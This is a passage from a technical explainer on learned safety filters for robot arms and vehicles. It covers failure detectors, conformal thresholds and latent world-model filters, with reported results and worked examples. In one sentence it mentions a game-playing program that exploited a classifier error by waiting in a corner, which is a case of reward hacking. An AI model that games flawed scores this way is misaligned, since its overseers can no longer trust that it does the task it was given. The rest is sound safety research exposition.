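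Most of these methods use the interventions to teach the controller its task rather than to train a permanent filter. The interventions are also ambiguous as failure labels, because people take over when a robot is making no progress or when it is about to do damage.

### Failure detectors for robot policies

A closer descendant of the Blocker is the runtime failure detector, which monitors a robot and raises an alarm if the task seems to be going wrong. Much recent work concerns *vision-language-action models*, single neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *SAFE* (2025), which introduced a detector of the same name, reports that these models succeed on 80–90% of attempts at familiar tasks but only 30–60% at new ones.

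The detector uses the activations inside the robot's own model just before it produces an action, rather than the camera image itself. A small network turns these activations into a failure score. The researchers found that the activations look similar in failed runs of different tasks, so one detector can serve many tasks. Training requires only a success or failure label for each run, with no need to mark when the run went wrong.

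The measure is how often the detector gives a failed run a higher score than a successful one, for which guessing gives 50%. On simulated tasks it had not trained on, the simpler of the detector's two versions averaged 78.0%, so it ranked more than one pair in five incorrectly. The best competing method averaged 73.9%. On tasks from training, the simpler version averaged 81.4%.

Performance can drop further when the surroundings change. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tested the same kind of detector with clutter, new objects, different lighting and reworded instructions. They then added runs with deliberate changes of this sort to the data for training it and setting its threshold. They report the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect detector and falls with both missed failures and false alarms. These are the results on a real robot arm, averaged over nine threshold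 settings:

| Detector | Model π0 | Model π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "failure" | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST | 0.54 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST improved on SAFE with both models, but with π0 neither detector did as well as predicting failure on every run. That strategy scores highly because about 58% of the π0 test runs failed, but it would be useless in practice because the robot could never finish a task. The average also includes some poorly chosen thresholds, so a well-chosen one may do better. Rajaprakash and colleagues warn that their detector may still miss failures under changes it was not trained on.

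None of these scores can serve directly as ℓ in a filter, partly because "failure" here means that the robot didn't complete its task. An arm that freezes harmlessly has therefore failed, while one that completes the job but knocks over a glass on the way may count as successful. Wan and colleagues report that, across benchmarks that measure safety separately from success, robots that complete more tasks are not safer.

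Detectors such as SAFE estimate whether the current controller will fail if it continues, not whether failure has already happened or whether another action could still prevent it. A high score may be a reason to switch controllers, but it doesn't identify which one to use, and stopping is not always safe for an arm that has just yanked a bag upwards. To choose an evasive action, a filter must evaluate states that the robot has not yet reached. Nakamura and colleagues' classifier can do this because it takes latent states as input, including ones that a world model has predicted.

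Planning makes classifier errors more harmful. The fallback policy looks for actions that lead to high values, so it may steer towards a real failure that the classifier has scored highly. Wan and colleagues similarly distinguish between using a classifier to sort existing recordings, where errors tend to average out, and having a controller search for high scores, where one rare error may be enough to misdirect it. The program that waited in the top corner of Road Runner exploited such an error.

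### Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

After training a classifier, an engineer can still choose the score below which a frame counts as a failure. Zero is the natural choice, but it comes with no guarantee about how many failures the classifier will miss. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that provides such a guarantee by setting the threshold from examples kept out of training.

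Suppose the engineer has 99 recorded failures that the classifier has never seen, each from a separate incident, and wants to miss at most 5% of future failures. She computes the classifier's score for each and ranks them from lowest, the most obvious failure, to highest, the one that looks safest. With n examples and a target miss rate α, the threshold is the score with rank

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

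which is 100 × 0.95 = 95. Her threshold is therefore the 95th lowest score, or the fifth highest.

If the next failure comes from the same source as the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The classifier misses it only if its score is above the threshold, which puts it in one of the top five places, so the chance of a miss is 5 in 100. If the threshold is 0.3, the engineer can use ℓ − 0.3 as the new margin. Safe frames that score between 0 and 0.3 then become false alarms, and the method doesn't limit how many there are.

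The 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 failures she might have collected. With her particular set, the true miss rate could be higher or lower, typically by about two percentage points. Stricter targets require more failures, and to promise at most one miss in a thousand, she would need at least 999.

She also needs separate incidents, since 99 frames of one spill would show only how the classifier scores that spill. And the next failure must resemble the ones she collected. If all 99 are spills from paper bags in daylight, the guarantee does not cover a spill from a glass jar at night, because that spill is not equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Using the filter can also break this condition because, as Wan and colleagues explain, a controller that adapts to a classifier's scores encounters different situations from those in the calibration data.

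*SAFE* sets its conformal prediction threshold from successful runs instead, so with a target of 5%, at most 5% of similar successful runs will trigger an alarm. This limits false alarms but not missed failures, since a detector that never raised an alarm would also meet the target.

### Labels that conflict or come too late

When annotators disagree about a picture, the classifier's best output can depend on the balance of safe and failure frames in the whole dataset. Suppose two annotators call a picture of a single sweet balanced on the rim of the bag safe, and one calls it a failure. If the labels had equal weight, the hinge loss would be smallest at ℓ = δ, the full score for a safe state, just as if all three had called it safe. With 9,000 safe frames and 1,000 failures, each failure label counts nine times as much as a safe label, so the one failure label outweighs the two safe ones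 and the best output is −δ.

An engineer can settle such disputes openly with a voting rule. If each of three annotators independently overlooks 10% of failures, a majority vote misses 2.8% and a rule that one vote is enough misses 0.1%, but the second rule produces more false alarms. Voting helps with slips of attention, but not when annotators mean different things by failure. If two of them think the robot should be allowed to touch a glass and the third doesn't, the engineer has to decide what the filter should prevent. Wan and colleagues note that researchers report a classifier's agreement with people far more often than the people's own error rate.

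Some failures become visible only after they happen. Suppose an arm puts a mug down too hard and cracks its base, and the crack shows only when someone lifts the mug two seconds later. At 15 frames a second, 30 frames show a cracked mug that looks intact. If the annotator marks the failure from the moment it becomes visible, F̂ leaves out the impact, the event the filter should prevent. If she also marks the 30 earlier frames as failures, they will look the same as hundreds of images of sound mugs that have the opposite label, and the classifier can't get both groups right from the image alone. A better label would use something recorded at the time, such as the force of the impact, provided the classifier also receives it as an input.

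SAFE gives each run a single label, so no one has to mark when a failure began. Training raises the score of every frame in a failed run, including frames from before anything went wrong. This helps with early warning, but it would be a problem in a failure set because, on a task where most runs fail, even the robot's starting position would be classed as a failure.

### Failures absent from the data

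If every failure in the training data is a spill, the hinge loss doesn't constrain the network's output for a picture of a scorched worktop. If the picture otherwise resembles the safe ones, the output will probably be positive. Conformal prediction can't correct this, because the 99 calibration failures don't include a scorched worktop either.

Some detectors learn only from successful runs and raise an alarm when the robot's situation differs from all of them, so they need no examples of failure. SAFE argues against this approach because a general-purpose robot constantly meets new tasks and objects, most of them harmless. Such a detector would stop the robot for a new tablecloth as well as for a fire, and it would miss a failure that looks like a successful run.

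The other response is to deliberately search for new kinds of failure. Saunders and colleagues suggested using programs that explore aggressively, or that train in simulation to seek out catastrophes, so that people can label many catastrophes early. A simulator can only produce accidents that its physics can represent, and a person still has to recognise each one as a failure.

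## Failure sets in the latent space of a world model

A failure classifier can recognise spilled sweets in a picture, but by then it is too late to prevent the spill. A filter has to predict where each possible movement of the arm would lead, and nobody has usable equations for sweets sliding in a soft bag. Nakamura and colleagues get these predictions from a *world model*, a neural network that learns from recordings how a robot's observations change with its actions. Their latent safety filter runs the same reachability computation as for the braking car, but on the model's latent states.

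### From a camera image to an override

The filter first uses an *encoder* to turn the latest camera images and the robot's own sensor readings into the latent state z. In the simplest of the paper's experiments, z has 544 numbers, whereas a single 128×128 colour image has 49,152. The world model's other part, the *transition model*, takes z and an action and predicts the next latent state, z′. Training on recorded runs adjusts the transition model until its predictions match what the encoder computes from the images that came next.

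In the second step, a small network trained with the hinge loss classifies z by computing a margin ℓ(z), and the specified failure set is F̂ = {z : ℓ(z) < 0}.

The third step is to compute a safety value function over the model's imagined futures:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions a of E[V(z′)] }

E is an average over the next states that the transition model predicts. Some world models predict only one next state, so no average is needed. When a model predicts several, averaging can hide an unlikely failure. Suppose an action has a 10% chance of leading to a spill, with a value of −1, and a 90% chance of leading to a state with a value of 0.8. The average is 0.62, which looks comfortably safe. Nakamura and colleagues mention that an engineer could instead use the worst of several sampled futures, which would make the filter more cautious.

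Finally, while the robot is working, the filter uses the transition model to predict the latent state that a proposed action leads to. If the value of that state is above a threshold ε, the filter allows the action. Otherwise, it switches to the fallback policy. In theory ε should be zero, but Nakamura and colleagues used 0.4 for one robot arm and 0.3 for another to allow for numerical errors and delays. The classifier's scores have no units, so a threshold of 0.3 doesn't correspond to any particular distance or time, and an engineer has to tune it by trial.

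### What discounting and learning cost

A grid with 544 dimensions is too large to store, so a neural network has to approximate V by reinforcement learning. The equation above has more than one solution, which is a problem for the network. For example, if no margin is below −10, a function that equals −10 everywhere satisfies the equation but marks every state as unsafe. The grid method avoids such solutions by starting from V = ℓ, but a neural network starts from random values.

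Nakamura and colleagues therefore use a discounted equation, which they credit to Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*:

V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), max over actions a of E[V(z′)] }

Because the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, each full pass of the computation shrinks the difference between any two candidate functions to at most γ times its previous size, so they all converge on a single answer. *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) had used discounting for the same purpose.

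The price is that the single answer is no longer exactly the right one. The discounted formula mixes in some of the present margin, which is never lower than the minimum it replaces, so discounting can only raise V. It can make a doomed state look safe but never the reverse. Suppose the margin is 1 until a spill and −1 from then on, and the spill is k steps away and unavoidable. The true value is −1, but the discounted value is 1 − 2γᵏ, which becomes positive if k is large enough:

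| γ | Longest warning, in steps | At 15 steps a second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 | 0.4 seconds |
| 0.995 | 138 | 9.2 seconds |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 7.7 minutes |

Nakamura and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.9999, so discounting introduced very little error. The direction of the error depends on the problem. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that discounting makes filters too cautious for robots that must reach a target as well as avoid failure.

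Learning V with a network weakens the guarantee more than discounting does, because the network's errors can go either way and have no known limit. To train the network in the simplest experiment, the software encodes a randomly chosen recorded observation, uses the transition model to predict the next 25 steps, and adjusts V towards the right-hand side of the equation at each step. It starts from a real observation because an arbitrary list of 544 numbers might not correspond to any scene, and it stops after 25 steps because predictions drift away from the recorded data. For robot arms, a second network learns the fallback policy at the same time. No real robot has to risk failure during this stage, but the exact theory no longer applies to the result, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation has no formal guarantee.

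### A car whose filter uses camera images

The first experiment used the simulated vehicle that must avoid a disc of radius 0.5 m, a task the grid method solves exactly. The latent filter received an overhead image and the vehicle's heading, and learned from 2,000 runs of random actions. A second filter received the true position and the true margin function. Both learned V with the same reinforcement learning software, so Nakamura and colleagues attribute any shortfall of the latent filter to its world model.

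They compared the sign of each learned V with the exact one across the state space. They also started the vehicle from 250 states where the exact controller could avoid the disc, and let each fallback policy try:

| Filter | Safe states marked unsafe | Unsafe states marked safe | F1, counting "safe" as positive | F1, counting "unsafe" as positive | Starts kept safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera image | 2.1% | 0.3% | 0.984 | 0.95 | 240 of 250 |
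| Full state | 0.8% | 1.1% | 0.987 | 0.96 | 246 of 250 |

The first two columns are percentages of all states. The paper reports F1 scores only with "safe" as the positive class. F1 is twice the number of correct positives, divided by the sum of that doubled number and all the errors. The image-based filter correctly marked 75.9% of states safe and made errors on 2.4%, so its F1 is 1.518/1.542, or 0.984. Because most states are safe, this score is higher than it would be with "unsafe" as the positive class. The filter correctly marked only 21.7% of states unsafe, which would give an F1 of 0.434/0.458, or about 0.95.

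Neither score distinguishes missed unsafe states from false alarms. About 22% of the states were unsafe. The image-based filter missed 1.4% of these and the full-state filter missed 5%, so the filter with less information was more cautious. But a filter must also choose a turn that escapes the danger, and the image-based filter still failed from ten of the 250 starts, compared with four for the full-state filter.

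### A model that never saw a right turn

Nakamura and colleagues then trained a world model on recordings in which the vehicle only drove straight or turned left. The disc was unchanged, but the unsafe set grew because the filter classified states as unsafe if avoiding the disc required a right turn.

Suppose the vehicle, whose tightest turn has a radius of 0.8 m, is on course to hit the disc 0.3 m to the right of its centre. It can avoid the disc by turning right if it starts the turn at least 0.69 m before it draws level with the centre. A left turn must start at least 1.2 m before, because it takes the vehicle across the front of the disc. At 0.9 m, the vehicle can still avoid the disc by turning right, but a filter that doesn't account for right turns will treat a collision as unavoidable.

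This error made the filter too cautious because the data lacked examples of an escape. Lacking examples of a way to fail is more dangerous. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) studies a vehicle whose world model was trained without examples of the vehicle entering the failure set. In both cases, the unsafe set could be wrong even if the engineer defined failure correctly.

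### Lifting a block between two others

In the second experiment, the simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling either. Its task controller, which the latent filter could override, had learned by trial and error, with a penalty for knocking blocks over. It often knocked them over anyway because the reward for lifting the green block outweighed the penalty.

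For comparison, Nakamura and colleagues tested SQRL, a method from constrained reinforcement learning. It used the same world model and the same failure classifier, but instead of a worst margin it learned the risk of an eventual failure, and it overrode the controller when the risk of an action exceeded a limit. The results cover 50 starting positions:

| Filter | Lifted safely | Toppled a block | Neither |
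|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The stricter version of SQRL toppled blocks in 11 runs and the latent filter in 10, so they were about equally safe, but the latent filter finished the task in 40 runs and the stricter SQRL in four. Without a filter, blocks toppled in 18 runs. With samples of this size, a filter with no effect would produce a gap as large as 18 to 10 in roughly one comparison out of ten, so the evidence that the latent filter improves safety is reasonable but not strong. The latent filter still let a block fall in one run out of five, which is far short of the guarantee in the theorem that inspired it.

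In the recorded run from this experiment, the value function flagged failure at step 14 and the classifier only at step 28. The blocks fell in every future that the world model predicted from step 14. The value function therefore identified part of the unsafe set that nobody had labelled, though a single run can't show how reliably it does so.

### Picking up an open bag of sweets

The third experiment used a real robot arm and an open bag of Skittles. The paper's lead author labelled the 1,300 recorded runs by hand in about two and a half hours, or seven seconds a run. Labelling was quick because a spill can't be undone. Once the annotator found the frame where a spill first became visible, every later frame counted as a failure.

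To test the filter, Nakamura and colleagues needed a controller that would spill sweets regularly, so they trained one on 100 demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end with the opening sealed. With the bag open, this controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs, often losing about 85% of the contents. With the filter, it spilled in four of 15. Three of those spills were one sweet each, and the fourth was 24% of the contents.

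A filter could achieve this by preventing the arm from lifting anything, so the filter was also tested with a good controller, which grasped the bag by the middle. That controller lost one sweet in 15 runs with the filter and one in 15 without it, and the filter didn't stop it from lifting the bag. When a person steered the arm by remote control, the filter blocked a sharp pull on the closed end, slowed a side-to-side movement, and did not interfere with a lift by the open end. It would be hard to make those distinctions with a hand-written limit on speed or tilt.

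In replays of one unsafe movement, the same filter also prevented spills from Skittles bags in other colours and on a black tablecloth. It failed with two kinds of M&Ms, probably because their bags are stiffer, move differently and were not in the world model's training data.

### A margin with the right sign and the wrong size

The filter in these experiments switches between two controllers, which may prevent a spill by leaving the arm stuck. A filter based on a control barrier function would adjust the action instead. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, explain why the learned V is poorly suited to this. Their filter chooses the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies

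Q(z, a) − ε ≥ α (V(z) − ε)

where Q(z, a) is the value after taking action a, V(z) is the value after taking the best action, and α is a number between 0 and 1. A value may fall by only a limited fraction at each step, so the filter has to know how much worse one safe action is than another.

A classifier's score seldom shows this, since training with the hinge loss may give very different scores to two equally safe states. The original filter squashed the scores into the range from −1 to 1 so that such states would count about the same. That suits a switch, but it leaves nearly every safe state with nearly the same score. Suppose a vehicle is approaching the disc and could turn sharply, turn gently or drive straight on. With ε = 0.05 and α = 0.85, invented but typical values might be:

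| | Sharp turn | Gentle turn | Straight on | Minimum allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded margin | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Saturated margin | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.77 |

All six values have the correct sign, because the vehicle could still escape after any of these actions. With the graded margin, the filter rules out driving straight on and the vehicle begins a gentle turn. With the saturated margin, the filter permits every action until a few steps later, when the value of driving straight on falls from about 0.9 to about −0.9 and the filter has to intervene abruptly.

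Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues also prove a bound on how steep V can be:

L_V ≤ L_ℓ × max{ 1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL_f) }

L_V and L_ℓ are the steepest slopes of the value function V and the margin ℓ, and L_f is the largest factor by which the distance between two nearby states can grow in one time step. If γ is 0.995 and L_f is 1.002, V can be at most 1.66 times as steep as ℓ. The proof requires γL_f to be less than 1, so for this γ the distance between states must grow by less than about 0.5% per step. According to the paper, contact between objects may break this condition, and nobody knows whether latent states satisfy it.

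The bound shows that a smooth margin is enough to make V smooth. The paper takes it to mean that a smooth margin is also necessary, but an upper limit on the steepness of V can't prove that a steep margin makes V steep. The support for that stronger conclusion comes from the experiments.

The remedy keeps the yes-or-no labels but changes the training loss. One term pushes the average score of safe states above that of failures. A second samples random points on straight lines between safe and failed latent states and penalises any difference between the slope of ℓ there and a chosen small number. Adding 5 to every score would leave both terms unchanged, so they don't fix where zero falls. A third term therefore penalises scores with the wrong sign. With this loss, the margin declines gradually towards failure, but it is measured in latent distance rather than metres.

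In a simulation with two discs, the largest jump in the margin during one 10 cm step of the vehicle fell from 1.2 to 0.17. The smoother classifier raised fewer false alarms, and its F1 score for safe states rose from 0.981 to 0.991, but its share of missed failures also rose, from about 4.6% to 7.1%. Filters built on it still avoided collisions in all 100 runs, compared with 96% to 97% of runs for filters built on the old classifier and 41% with no filter.

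With the smooth margin, replacing the switch with a barrier function reduced the average size of an override by 45%, from 2.0 to 1.1. With the old margin, the same change reduced it by only 13%, from 1.5 to 1.3. The smooth margin's larger reduction is partly due to the switch's larger average override with that margin. Between the two barrier functions, the average override was only about 15% smaller with the smooth margin.

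The clearest benefit appeared on the real arm with the bag of sweets, in 60 trials of each filter:

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier function, old margin | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier function, smooth margin | 0% | 20% | 80% |

All three filters prevented every spill, so the smooth margin made the arm more useful but no safer. The filter with the smooth margin guided the arm towards a better grasp, while the others only held it still. Reinforcement learning normally evaluates V along the fallback policy's cautious movements, which gives the filter little training on the actions that a task controller proposes. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues therefore also changed the training, taking half the imagined runs from the task controller. In a separate test without this mixing, the filter behaved erratically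 and spilled sweets in 20% of trials.

### Whether specification is as easy as training a classifier

Nakamura and colleagues claim that their method makes specifying a constraint "as easy as learning a classifier". The bag-of-sweets experiment partly supports this. One person defined a spill in an afternoon by looking at pictures, without a formula, a physics model or demonstrations of how to recover. The software computed the unsafe set and the fallback policy automatically.

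The filter needs more than a classifier, however. It can only protect against outcomes that the world model can predict, so the world model, like the classifier, needs recordings of failures. Each new constraint also requires a new value function. The labels define failure as a visible spill, so the filter is not trained to stop the arm from crushing the sweets inside the bag.

The claim also assumes that the latent state contains the information the classifier needs. World models are trained to predict, so an encoder may discard a detail that matters for safety if it contributes little to prediction. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) tests this with a simulated ball in a maze that contains a randomly placed block, visible only to the camera. The classifiers predict whether the ball will hit something during a push or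 while braking afterwards. The paper uses conformal prediction to set each classifier's threshold to miss about 2% of these collisions.

They compared three latent states. The first came from an ordinary world model. The second came from a world model that also learned to predict the safety labels, and the third from a separate encoder that learned from the labels alone. One measure, the *overlap*, groups similar latent states and actions into cells and gives the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazard. Another uses 600 pairs of scenes that are identical except for the position of the block, so that the same push is safe in one and a hazard in the other:

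| Source of the latent state | Overlap | Pairs told apart | Block hazards missed | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0.96–0.97 | 0% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| World model with safety labels | 0.94–0.96 | 10% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 0.44–0.46 | 86% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

The pairs are a better test than the overlap, because the overlap depends on the size of the cells and a trained classifier can separate states within a cell. The ordinary world model gave the two scenes of each pair almost the same latent state. Its filter made the same decision about both scenes every time, and a better classifier could not have helped, because the two latent states barely differed. The overall miss rate of 2% hid this failure because most hazards were walls, whose positions never changed.

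The second row is relevant to the latent safety filter because Nakamura and colleagues trained the classifier together with the world model in both of their simulations. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) explains that joint training should, in theory, make the latent state retain the information the constraint requires. In the maze, joint training made it retain very little more. Mootz and colleagues studied only one environment, though, with a single training run for each of the first two designs. The candy-bag filter shows that a latent state can hold enough information about a spill, but an engineer has to check this for each hazard, for instance with pairs of scenes that differ only in the hazard.

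Nakamura and colleagues note that even if the software solved their latent equation perfectly, their filter would guarantee only that the robot does its best to avoid failure "in its representation of the world". That representation depends on the data used to train the world model and the classifier. In the maze, it often had no block in it, so the ball could hit the block even if the filter kept the ball out of every latent state that it scored as a failure.

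## When the latent state or the world model is wrong

In the maze, the filter failed because its latent state left out the block. A filter can also fail when its latent state is complete but the robot meets a situation unlike the training data, where the world model's predictions are little better than guesses. A world model can also be wrong about a scene that looks familiar. For example, a road with black ice may look just like the dry roads a model was trained on, so the model will predict a normal stop. These faults need different remedies, because a method that detects one may miss the others. All of them can occur even if every training label is correct.

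### A vehicle that stayed on the hot plate

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, by Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, studies hazards that a camera cannot see. Its simplest experiment simulates a vehicle on a surface with a hot disc in the middle. The vehicle heats up on the disc and cools twice as fast off it. It fails if its heat, on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeds 0.8. In infrared images, a hotter vehicle looks brighter. In colour images, a vehicle on the disc looks the same however hot it is, and an overheated vehicle looks burnt only after it leaves the disc.

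The researchers trained one latent filter on colour images and another on both colour and infrared images, using 4,000 runs of random actions. In the tests, the vehicle started on the disc, cool and standing still, so a working filter had to drive it off before it overheated. The filter trained with infrared accelerated the vehicle off the disc, while the filter trained only on colour images kept it there and it overheated.

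The labels were correct because they came from the vehicle's true heat. But hot and cool vehicles looked alike on the disc, so the classifier could recognise a failure only after a burnt vehicle had left. The learned failure set F̂ therefore covered vehicles that looked burnt, instead of those that were too hot, as in F*. Since a vehicle never looks burnt while it stays on the disc, the fallback policy, which chose the actions with the highest predicted margin, kept it there.

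### Lifting a pan of wax

Kim and colleagues repeated the test with a real robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate. The wax counted as overheated above 72°C, and software labelled the recordings from the infrared image. The world models learned from 180 recordings in which a person used the arm to lift the pan. In the tests, the task controller simply held the pan on the hotplate, so the filter had to lift it. Each of three filters had 20 trials:

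| Images used at run time | Images reconstructed in training | Pan lifted | Temperature when the filter intervened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Colour | 15% | 68.7 ± 6.1°C |
| Colour and infrared | Colour and infrared | 100% | 70.9 ± 1.5°C |
| Colour | Colour and infrared | 100% | 67.4 ± 4.2°C |

The paper gives temperatures as brightness in the infrared image. The conversion to degrees assumes that brightness rises linearly over the recorded range of 57 to 77°C. This is consistent with the paper, which pairs a brightness of 0.75 with 72°C.

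The world model in the bottom row was trained to reconstruct infrared images as well as colour ones, but it received only colour images as input, so a robot that uses it doesn't need an infrared camera. The extra training couldn't reveal a temperature that the colour images don't show, and the filter still intervened at widely varying temperatures. The improvement seems to have come from better predictions of what lifting does. In one recorded run, the colour-only model predicted that the wax would overheat even while the arm was lifting the pan. If lifting and waiting both appear to end in failure, the predictions give the fallback policy no basis for choosing to lift. The colour-only filter often intervened early enough, but in 17 of the 20 trials its fallback policy left the pan on the hotplate.

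In every trial the pan needed lifting, so a filter that always lifted it immediately would also have scored 100%. The temperature at which each filter lifted the pan is therefore important. The filter with an infrared camera lifted it when the wax was, on average, about 1°C below the limit. The filter that had infrared only in training lifted it at almost 5°C below the limit, which would be a problem if the wax were supposed to melt.

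Kim and colleagues also tested how well each world model predicted overheating about five seconds ahead. The colour-only model had an F1 score of 0.90, which sounds good for a model whose filter left the pan on the hotplate in 85% of trials. As with the image-based car, this score counts "safe" as the positive class. The model correctly predicted 75.1% of cases as safe and 8.3% as unsafe. It missed a failure in 1.8% and raised a false alarm in 14.9%. With "unsafe" as the positive class, the same figures give

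F1 = (2 × 8.3) / (2 × 8.3 + 1.8 + 14.9) = 0.50

Nearly two-thirds of its alarms were false. The same change lowered the F1 of the model with infrared images only from 0.99 to 0.87, so the difference in F1 between the two models grew from 0.09 to 0.37.

### Measuring what a picture reveals

Accuracy can also make a sensor look more useful than it is. Suppose the wax is overheated in 10 of 100 frames: 6 of the 10 where it looks melted and 4 of the 90 where it looks solid. Someone who answers "overheated" whenever the wax looks melted will be right in 92 frames, only 2 more than someone who answers "safe" every time without looking.

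Kim and colleagues therefore use *mutual information*, which measures how much a picture reduces the uncertainty about the label:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Y is the label and X is the picture. The *entropy* H(Y) measures uncertainty about the label in bits, and H(Y | X) is the average entropy that remains after seeing the picture. If the label is "unsafe" with probability p, its entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 0 when the label is certain and 1 when the odds are even. In the example, the entropy is 0.47 bits before seeing the picture and 0.33 bits afterwards. The picture removes 0.14 bits, or 29% of the uncertainty, even though the answers based on it are 92% accurate.

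Nobody can calculate H(Y | X) exactly for real images, so the researchers estimate it. They pass each image through the world model's encoder and train a simple linear classifier to predict the probability of failure from the result. The classifier's average error, measured in bits, can't be lower than the true H(Y | X), apart from sampling error. Subtracting it from H(Y) therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information. Dividing by H(Y) gives the share of uncertainty removed:

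| Experiment | Accuracy, colour | Accuracy, infrared | Uncertainty removed, colour | Uncertainty removed, infrared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle on hot disc | 86.4% | 98.2% | 18% | 91% |
| Pan of wax | 87.0% | 96.9% | 22% | 80% |

The accuracies differ by 10 to 12 percentage points, but the shares of uncertainty removed differ by 58 to 73. A low value doesn't prove that the picture lacks the information, because the encoder may have discarded it or a linear classifier may be too simple to find it. The wax estimates also came from only 40 recordings, four of them kept for the final evaluation.

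The world model with infrared supervision scored 15% on this measure, slightly below the ordinary colour model, yet its filter lifted the pan every time. The measure tests whether a picture shows the current danger, not whether the model can predict the effect of an action.

The measure also depends on where the labels come from. The wax labels came from the infrared camera, so the measure could show what the colour camera missed. If someone had labelled the colour images by eye, marking wax that looked melted, the images would have predicted the labels almost perfectly. The measure would then not have shown that the colour camera misses hot wax that still looks solid.

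### A full bottle that looks like an empty one

A camera may show a failure clearly once it has happened but give no warning beforehand. In another experiment by Kim and colleagues, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. Colour images removed 96% of the uncertainty about whether rice had spilled, but they couldn't show whether the bottle was full. A touch sensor on the robot's finger helped determine whether it was.

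The researchers let the arm spill rice from a full bottle 50 times and recorded what each world model had predicted for the movement that caused the spill. The colour-only model had predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill in more than half of these cases, while the model with touch had done so only once.

The researchers then used conformal prediction to set each filter's threshold so that it would allow about 12% of spills. The filter with touch blocked a movement if the predicted chance of a spill was 24% or more. The colour-only filter had to block at 2%. Each filter then had 50 trials with a full bottle and 50 with an empty one:

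| Filter | Full bottle: pour allowed | Empty bottle: pour allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 14% | 18% |
| Colour and touch | 14% | 60% |

The new threshold made the colour-only filter about as safe as the filter with touch, but it also blocked 82% of the harmless movements with an empty bottle. The colour-only filter couldn't distinguish the two bottles, so it treated them almost alike.

### The cost of shared latent states

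Mootz and colleagues state that if a safe state and a dangerous one have the same latent state, any filter that receives only the latent state and the proposed action must make the same decision about both, so it will be wrong about one of them. A filter set to miss very few hazards will refuse the action in both.

Two recorded images almost never produce exactly the same latent state, so the overlap, the measure from the maze, is calculated over cells of similar states. Mootz and colleagues prove that if a filter makes one decision per cell and accepts none of the recorded hazards, the overlap is the smallest share of safe actions it can refuse.

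Suppose the recordings contain 100 safe actions and 10 hazards in three cells:

| Cell | Safe actions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 20 | 9 |

Cells B and C both contain hazards, so a filter that accepts no hazards must refuse 50 safe actions, and the overlap is 50%. If the filter may miss one hazard in ten, it can accept cell B and refuse only 20 safe actions. Excluding one rare hazard can therefore mean refusing the many safe actions that share its cell.

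The maze comparison used 100 groups of latent states. With 200 groups, overlap fell from about 0.97 to 0.85 for the ordinary world model and from about 0.45 to 0.37 for the separate safety encoder. The safety encoder had the lowest overlap at every cell size tested.

Mootz and colleagues also ran the three designs, which use the safety labels in different places, at several permitted rates of missed hazards, and measured how many safe actions each filter refused:

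| Permitted miss rate | Classifier on finished world model | Labels used in world model's training | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 66.8% | 64.3% | 28.0% |
| 2% | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| 10% | 10.5% | 10.9% | 7.2% |
| 20% | 4.1% | 4.2% | 4.4% |

The separate encoder helps most when the filter has to be strict, and its advantage disappears if the filter may miss one hazard in five. Not every refusal is due to missing information, though. A similar classifier given the exact positions of the ball and the block still refused 25.9% of safe actions at the 2% level, more than the classifier with the separate encoder.

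The filter on the ordinary world model refused most pushes, but this caution didn't make up for the missing block. In the 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, it refused the push in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116. It therefore refused 484 safe pushes and still allowed 116 collisions.

When Mootz and colleagues connected the filters to a planner, it hit walls less often with the filters that rejected more actions. Wall collisions ended 1% of runs or fewer with the filters on the two world-model latents, 6% with the filter on the separate encoder, and 37% with no filter. But the planner also reached only about half as many goals with the two stricter filters as with the one on the separate encoder.

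A separate encoder can recover a detail that the world model discarded, such as the block, but not something the sensors never recorded, such as the rice in the opaque bottle.

### Treating unfamiliar situations as failures

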